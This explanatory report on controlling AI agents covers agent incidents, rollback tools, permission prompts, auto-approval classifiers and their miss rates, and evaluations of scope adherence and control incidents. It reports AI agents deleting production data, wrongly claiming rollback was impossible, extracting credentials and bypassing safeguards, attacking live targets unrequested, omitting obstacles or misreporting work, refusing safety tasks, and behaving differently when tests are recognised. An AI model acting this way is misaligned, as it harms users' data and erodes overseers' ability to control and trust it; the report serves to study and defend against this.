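Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's context. Such text can make a destructive command less likely, but it can't block one. Once the model wrote the command, nothing stopped the software from running it. An enforced freeze would remove the agent's write access to the database until someone restored that access.

The PocketOS agent also had rules. The one it later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the model would have had to apply the rule to a case its wording didn't cover. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the deletion however the model interpreted the rule.

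The harness can also drop rules when it condenses older messages. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the condensed versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. They also cite a study of instruction files for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. An operator can look for the same gap by asking, for each rule, what would happen if the model ignored it.

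### What an agent's damage report is worth

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presents this as a confession. The list is useful because anyone can check it against the rules and the command. The claim that it guessed is weaker evidence, like any reason a model gives after the fact.

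The Replit agent said that a rollback was impossible, but it had no good basis for saying so because it lacked access to the documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started again from nothing even though a rollback would have worked.

At PocketOS, the misleading information came from documentation and a dashboard, so the best evidence of whether data can be recovered is an attempted restore, preferably into a separate copy, together with an answer from the hosting company. The operator should first revoke the agent's access because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can worsen the damage while trying to repair it.

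### Preventing, limiting and undoing harm

The operator can try to prevent a harmful action, limit its effects, or undo it afterwards. A control that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

| Aim | Main controls | What would have helped SaaStr | What would have helped PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the action | Separate test and production systems, least privilege, dry runs | A separate production database | A token that worked only in staging |
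| Limit its reach | Caps on spending, rate and size; automatic stops | A cap on how many records one command may delete | A block on deleting a volume in use |
| Undo it | Protected snapshots, delayed deletion, compensating actions | Correct information about the rollback | The 48-hour delay that the dashboard already had |

Separating test and production systems works only if the agent cannot access any production credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token in a stray file gave access to production. Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions its task requires, so a leaked one can do little damage.

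In a dry run, software works out what an action would do without carrying it out. Many databases can do this with a transaction, a group of changes that becomes permanent only when the program confirms it. The harness can run a deletion inside a transaction and count the affected records. If the task was to remove one duplicate and the count is 1,206, the harness cancels the transaction and no records are deleted. Similarly, Replit lets developers test an app on a temporary copy of production before publishing. Dry runs are harder with outside services, such as payment companies, unless they provide a test mode.

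Spending and rate limits are useful when harm builds up gradually, as with a series of wrong refunds. They would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single call deleted everything. Calls like that need a limit on the size of each action, for example 50 records per command. An automatic stop ends the agent's run when a count passes a threshold. It should also cancel the agent's credentials, because a message telling the model to stop is only another instruction in its context, which it may not follow.

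A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete snapshots, overwrite them or shorten their retention period, so the safest place for them is a separate account. Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, keeps the data for a while after someone deletes it. The delay has to be longer than it takes to notice the mistake, so 48 hours is too short if an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday.

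Restoring an old snapshot can also destroy data, because it discards every legitimate change made since. Replit warns that after a point-in-time restore, the owner can go back further but not forward again. Taking a new snapshot just before restoring avoids this problem.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Some actions leave nothing to restore. A compensating action, such as charging a customer again after a mistaken refund, offsets an earlier action without erasing it.

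| Action | Type | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database edit | Reversible if an earlier copy exists | Restore the old value | Decisions people made while the value was wrong |
| Refund | Compensable | Charge the customer again or ask for the money back | Fees, or a customer who refuses to pay |
| Sent email | Irreversible | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have forwarded it |

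Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. Railway's delay made deleting a volume through its API reversible for 48 hours, and an email program that holds each message for ten minutes makes sending reversible for that long. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding an agent's external actions in a buffer, where software could check them first, reduced irreversible mistakes.

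Recovering deleted data may not undo the harm caused by losing it. PocketOS got its bookings back, but too late for the customers who had arrived on Saturday morning. An operator can let an agent freely take actions that are fully reversible, cap those whose harm can be compensated for, and require human approval for those whose harm can't be repaired.

### Thirty-seven destructive actions a year

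Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is destructive. The agents then take 3.65 million actions a year, about 37 of them destructive. If restoration works 95% of the time, about two of the 37 go unrecovered. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one unrecovered loss in a year is about 84%.

Backups alone would have to work 99.7% of the time to reduce this to one unrecovered loss every ten years. Adding prevention is probably easier. If a check blocked nine in ten destructive actions and backups still worked 95% of the time, there would be about one unrecovered loss every five and a half years.

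This calculation assumes that the check and the backups fail independently. A token that can delete both a database and its backups breaks that assumption. So does a backup program that stopped working in March without anyone noticing, because every restore of later data will fail. The 95% also has to come from practice restores, and 59 in a row must succeed to support a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The count of destructive actions doesn't measure how much damage each one does, so an action that deletes one record counts the same as one that destroys a company.

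### When the check itself breaks

When a check crashes, times out or loses its connection, the harness can either block the action until the check works again (failing closed) or let the action through unchecked (failing open).

Suppose the same company has a check that catches every destructive action when it works, but is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Failing closed delays about 3,650 actions a year. Failing open lets them run unchecked, and if one in 100,000 is destructive, about one destructive action gets through every 27 years. Failing closed is therefore worth it if a destructive action costs more than 100,000 times as much as a delay, or more than $10,000 if a delay costs 10 cents.

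The figures support failing open for minor actions, but they are based on outages happening at random. An attacker who knows that a check fails open can overload it on purpose and then act. If the check fails closed, an attacker can overload it to halt the company's work. Staff under pressure may also switch off a check that often blocks them.

Operators can choose different settings for different actions. Reading an order can fail open while deleting a table fails closed, so an outage delays only a few actions. Blocking isn't always the safe choice. For example, blocking an agent from freezing a stolen bank card lets the thief keep spending.

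### Rewinding an agent to an earlier state

Some researchers have built tools that let an agent undo its own work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Before each decision by the model, the software records a checkpoint, which consists of the model's context and the state of the files in the working folder.
2. When the agent judges that its current approach is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned.
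3. The software restores both the context and the files, then adds the note to the context.
4. The agent continues from that point.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. A run ended when the agent completed the task or failed on the same requirement five times in a row. An agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one with and without AgentRewind. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agent continued without it.

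In one task, the agent had to repair an image library and catalogue some files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting made the cataloguing tool overwrite all six. The ordinary agent couldn't recreate them exactly. An agent that started over recovered them but lost its finished repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the tool, kept the repairs and completed the task.

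The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then worked from an outdated description of its files.

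The 25.6-point gain is probably larger than most operators would see. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks themselves, and many involve commands whose effects are hard to undo, which suits a tool for rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, performance rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also had a program that warned them something was wrong, whereas the PocketOS agent had no such warning before it deleted the volume.

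The tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent request a rollback by giving a reason, but the request cannot directly change the environment. This seems safer than giving the agent the restore command, since a mistaken restore can also destroy data.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It cannot undo network requests or changes made in outside services, so it would not have restored the volume at Railway. A rollback can also miss leftover data within the operator's own systems. Servers that run models often store intermediate calculations from a conversation to save time. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the model's context. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

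Rewinding can also lead an agent to repeat an action that rewinding can't undo. If an agent issues a refund and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, its restored context doesn't show the refund. Unless its note mentions the refund, the agent may issue it again. The harness therefore needs to store its record of external actions, including the idempotency keys that prevent double payments, outside the state that gets rolled back.

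## Permission prompts and automatic checks in coding agents

Human approval protects against irreversible actions only if the person reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and Anthropic has published how often developers approve the agent's requests. The company has also introduced two features that reduce the number of permission prompts, a sandbox in October 2025 and a classifier called auto mode in early 2026. Most of the figures in this section come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its agent working with fewer interruptions.

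### Prompts, a sandbox and a classifier

Under manual approval, Claude Code can read files but must ask before editing them or running most commands. The harness shows the developer the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. A few harmless commands, such as those that print text, run without a prompt.

A sandbox makes most of these prompts unnecessary by limiting what a command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how it works:

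1. The developer chooses which folders and internet domains commands may use. By default, they can change files only in the current working folder.
2. The operating system enforces the file limits on each command and on any program that the command starts.
3. Internet traffic goes through a separate program outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved domains.
4. Commands that stay within the limits run without a prompt. If one needs something else, the developer decides.

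In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, but the company doesn't say how many sessions it counted. The built-in sandbox covers only commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the computer unless the developer puts the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Auto mode replaces the person with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the sequence:

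1. Tools that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and reverse.
2. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, which might mislead it.
3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
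4. If the first stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode is designed to block this kind of deletion.

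Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How little an approval can tell

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command, though they may also have more reasons to dislike a plan.

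To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At these rates, approval can do little to reduce the chance that an action is harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. If reviewers approve 97% of all actions but catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, about 8.6 of the 970 approved actions are harmful. The chance that an action is harmful is therefore 1% before review and 0.89% after approval. A log full of approvals could help a company show that it has human oversight, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but it would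 provide almost no evidence that the actions were safe.

Real developers probably catch more than 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though people may understate this.

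*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports fell into both groups. A developer who sees only a script's name can't tell what the script will delete, however carefully they read the prompt.

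People do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these, a far better result than Anthropic's testers achieved. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and overreach was common enough for people to expect it.

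Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred ten others to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system asked them about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time. The 67% figure is less certain, because Yan recruited part of the third group separately and participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

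### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the classifier blocks a safe action, and a miss when it allows a harmful one. The false alarm rate is the share of all safe actions that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful actions that it allows. Anthropic measured them on three sets:

| Test set | Size and origin | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 10,000, from Anthropic employees' work | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
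| Actions that overstepped a request | 52, from real sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| Attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000, generated for the test | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to daily work, but it is based on nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also excludes harm that neither the employee nor the later review caught.

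In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to try to fix this, but every version it tested made the classifier worse overall.

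Later tests gave lower miss rates. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Only this drop shows an improvement, because the other figures come from different sets of actions.

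### One thousand actions under each arrangement

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful. The 1% figure keeps the arithmetic easy, and the real share in ordinary work is probably lower. The table applies the published rates to all 1,000 actions, on the assumption that harmful actions are as likely as safe ones to stay within the sandbox.

| Arrangement | Safe actions interrupted (of 990) | Harmful actions that run (of 10) |
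|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 |
| A person approves each action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones | 990 | 8.6 |
| A sandbox removes 84% of prompts, and the same person answers the rest | 158 | 9.8, of which 8.4 stay inside the sandbox |
| The classifier, with 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses | 4 | 1.7 |

A person who never missed anything would let no harmful action through, but would still be interrupted 990 times. The sandbox looks worst in the last column because the table counts actions rather than the damage they do. An action inside the sandbox can still ruin the project's files, but not the rest of the computer. The four false alarms are less disruptive than prompts, since the agent usually tries another way without involving anyone.

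If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about four safe actions and have a 17% chance of missing the harmful one.

An agent that doesn't wait for approval can also do more in a day, and at these rates, five times as many actions would result in as much harm as the inattentive reviewer lets through. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which suggests that most are well short of a fivefold increase, though an agent that runs all night might not be.

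### Judging a command by its text

Auto mode did less well in independent tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested it on requests that deliberately left the target or scope unclear. According to Yan, auto mode missed some escalations.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% for an agent without an approval step. On 102 further tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. The agents without approval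 also ran in a different harness, which makes the reduction in harm uncertain.

A command's text doesn't determine its effect. The same build command can clear temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a file it refers to. Caper, a tool built by Wu and colleagues, therefore runs each command in a sandbox first, with the network off. A model then reviews a short report of what changed, and the software keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

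This comparison is better controlled because the agent and the reviewing model stayed the same. But the same researchers built Caper and the second set of tasks, and neither set included an attacker who adapts to Caper. Like AgentRewind, Caper can't undo effects on outside services.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox without network access and can typically change files only in its current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It must request approval to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these requests to a separate agent instead of a person, without changing the sandbox's limits. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact.

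OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop to ask a person for approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval, and that the automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. As with human reviewers, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer catches harmful requests. The reviewer also never checks actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could delete a day's work there without triggering a review.

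A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides some evidence that Auto-review helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The comparison between companies is weak because the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser connection. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wants more independent confirmation.

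### Which decisions to leave to a person

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the classifier typically errs about what the user agreed to, which the user knows. People also seem to notice the requests that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Automatic review can also take control away from users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, a model reviewer that users can barely influence.

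The case for replacing routine approvals is that many developers have already stopped giving them. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. For developers who work this way, a classifier with a 17% miss rate is a clear gain. Among real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

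The case for replacing permission prompts with automatic checks seems stronger for routine commands than for high-stakes work. Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and it advises developers to review major changes to live systems themselves. It also recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's view that safety depends on fixed limits on file and network access, not on prompts or models alone.

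A sensible setup would run everything in a sandbox, let a classifier handle routine requests to go beyond it, and ask a person about the overall plan and the few actions that can't be undone. The prompts to that person should describe in plain language what the action would do, including what it would delete and whether a copy exists. The classifier's published miss rate is 17%, so the person would have to catch more than 83% of harmful requests to do better. An employer can test this by planting errors for the person to catch.

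## A model withheld because it exceeded its authorised scope

Permission checks have fewer actions to block if the agent rarely tries to go beyond its task. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

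The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Jain, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model. In some tests, it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. "Deceptive" suggests intent, which is hard to establish, but testers can count mismatches between a model's account and the log without determining what caused them.

OpenAI seems to have published neither the test scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders know roughly what went wrong, but not how often or how far the model fell short. OpenAI gave up a product launch by withholding the model, which is some evidence that it enforces its threshold.

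Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. In the same month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI called the cancellation and the pause separate decisions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Training has since resumed, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that frontier models now train without live internet access.

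On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, so that problem does not seem to be fully solved.

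### A failure that passes all five tests

Suppose a customer asks the shop's refund assistant to refund a broken vase. The assistant refunds the vase and also refunds $12 in delivery charges on two earlier parcels because they arrived late. The manager had authorised it to refund only what customers ask for.

| Property | What a tester would find |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The assistant tells the customer exactly what it refunded and why |
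| Injection resistance | Nobody planted any instructions |
| Tool predictability | Every call has a valid form, and ten runs produce the same three refunds |
| Auditability | The log shows all three refunds, and that the customer asked for only one |
| Failure safety | The $12 is far below the cap, and staff can charge it back |

Auditability comes closest to catching the problem, because a reviewer can see from the log that nobody authorised two of the refunds. But the auditability test counts only refunds that a reviewer cannot reconstruct, and both of these can be fully reconstructed. The missing property is scope adherence, since the assistant did more than its operator had authorised.

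### How testers measure scope adherence

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. The difficulty matters because an agent that can finish its task within its authorised scope has little reason to overstep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

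A second method is to replay real work in a simulation and look for violations. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a safeguard on the live system. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

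The two methods give very different rates for the same older model, 48% and about 0.13%, largely because an unauthorised action would help in every run of the first method but not in most ordinary tasks. A useful metric is the number of runs with an unauthorised action divided by the number of runs in which such an action would have helped. As with injection resistance, testers also need to report how many tasks the agent completed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before the work is finished, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles.

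Astra's improvement over Sol also depends on the test. Oversteps disappeared in the test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, but serious flags fell by only about half on replayed work. Training may have dealt with that kind of incident better than with overstepping in general, though the tests also differ in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

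Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI found that the model completed unrequested supply-chain attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker gets malicious code into software that others install. The tests were fully simulated and ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

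Astra ranks as safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but more dangerous in AISI's result. Part of the difference may come from skill, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks and Sol may sometimes have tried and failed. Counting attempts as well would help to separate a model's willingness to overstep from its ability to do so.

Models also overstep outside simulations. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers turned off, took the other two. The 8% rate combines results from all the models tested, so it is not the rate for either of these two.

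### Five phases for a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's control. The practices are voluntary and draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents, as ExecutiveGov reports. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too. The National Law Review describes the five phases:

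| Phase | Number of practices | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Restrict access, expect agents to find weaknesses, and have leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 2 | Monitor the model, harness, computer and network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve the evidence, stop the affected run, pause similar agents and cancel credentials |
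| Recover | 1 | Rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 3 | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, notify the government and share lessons publicly |

Some of this would have changed how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident. For example, the agencies want models from a different family to cross-check key facts, but the outside investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

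The agencies also warn that training a model after an incident can make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If developers penalise a model only when a monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may learn to avoid detection. OpenAI's plan to correct GPT-6.1's faults with reinforcement learning carries this risk, because rewards can depend only on observed behaviour.

### What the definition clarifies

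A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. A control incident originates with the AI system itself, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident originates with an attacker. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face. A NIST presentation from May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), had listed other roles for AI in an incident, including as the target and as a tool for deceiving people.

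An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the agencies exclude actions caused by a prompt injection or by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. This distinction helps an operator decide what to fix. If planted text caused a shop's agent to issue an unwanted refund, the shop should look at how that text could influence a payment. If nobody prompted the refund, better separation of trusted and untrusted text won't help, and the shop should look at the model's training and the agent's permissions.

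The limits can be implicit, so an operator doesn't have to foresee and forbid every unwanted action. This matters because AISI found that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A significant action would still meet the definition, whichever reason the model gave.

### Mixed cases

Instructed and uninstructed actions are harder to separate when several causes combine. Suppose a planted message tells an agent to copy a file, but the agent lacks access, so it searches the computer for a password and uses it. The attacker asked only for the copy. Classifying the whole event as a prompt injection would hide that the agent searched for and used the password without being told to.

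If one agent decides on its own to attack a company and persuades 50 others to join, the first agent's action is uninstructed. Whether the others' actions are also uninstructed depends on whether another agent can be an adversary, which the published definition does not make clear.

An agent may follow instructions that come from neither its operator nor an adversary. For example, it might switch off a security check because an old installation guide includes that step. The guide's author meant no harm, so the action appears to count as uninstructed even though the agent followed an instruction.

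Vague requests, such as the one asking Claude Code to "clean up old branches", cause a similar difficulty. People could also disagree about what counts as "significant". One unrequested $12 refund probably doesn't, but 10,000 might.

Investigators often won't know the cause at first, so an operator could record separately which limit the model broke and where the instruction came from, with "mixed" and "unknown" among the possible sources. A company that otherwise reports only control incidents would then still count injections.

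### Whether scope needs its own property

Scope adherence could arguably fit under tool predictability if unauthorised calls count as invalid. This works for the refund assistant. If the answer key for the broken vase allows one refund and the assistant makes three, the extra two are deviations and it fails the test, even if it makes the same three refunds every time.

It works less well for open-ended tasks. A programmer can fix a bug in many legitimate ways, so testers can't list every correct sequence of tool calls and have to specify what is off limits instead. A single rate can also obscure how serious the errors are. An agent that looks up an order twice in 2% of cases would get the same score as one that issues unrequested refunds in 2%.

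Failure safety is the other candidate, because an agent can't overstep in ways its permissions block. Least privilege is probably the best control available, but permissions often allow more than the agent is authorised to do. The assistant needs the payment tool for the vase, and the same access lets it refund the delivery charges. Failure safety also measures harm, so it gives almost no weight to an agent regularly ignoring its limits if this has so far done little damage.

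Resistance to prompt injection is separate from adherence to authorised scope. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, while unrequested attacks became more common in AISI's simulation. The tests are not directly comparable, but a buyer who took a good injection score as evidence of scope adherence could have been misled.

For an assistant with a few fixed tools, scope can be one item in the predictability test, provided evaluators report it separately. An agent with broad access and an open-ended task needs a separate scope test with a written boundary and a threshold.

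### Required actions left undone

An agent can also cause harm by doing too little. Suppose a customer asks about a delivery and mentions that a stranger has been using their account. The shop's policy requires the assistant to alert staff, but it only answers the delivery question. The answer is correct and the assistant has stayed within its authority, but the stranger can keep placing orders. The federal definition of a control incident wouldn't normally cover this failure, because it concerns actions that agents take.

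To measure omissions, testers need a list of duties and planted cases in which each applies. The metric is the number of missed duties divided by the number required. Code can keep a case marked as account theft open until someone has alerted staff, but a person or a model has to recognise the theft first.

GPT-6.2 also tends to leave out known obstacles, which is another kind of omission. An agent might truthfully report that it exported 9,700 customer records without mentioning that another 300 failed. A tool that checks each claim against its source would find no error. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that holds up a task.

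Refusals can also leave duties undone. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-relevant tasks. An open refusal at least lets staff give the work to someone else. A developer that trains a model to be more cautious about its scope should check that the training doesn't increase omissions and refusals.

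### When a model recognises a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of scope tests and never oversteps in those, but oversteps in 10% of all other runs that tempt it to. Its measured rate is 2%, while its real rate is 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5% and the model looks four times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

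This could affect every property covered here. A model might check its facts more carefully when it expects grading, or use only recorded tools during an audit exercise. Limits enforced in ordinary code are least affected. A spending cap, for example, works the same way whatever the model believes about its situation.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse, because a model that classifies a target as fake may be more likely to attack it. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced Astra's behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow the evaluation's instructions.

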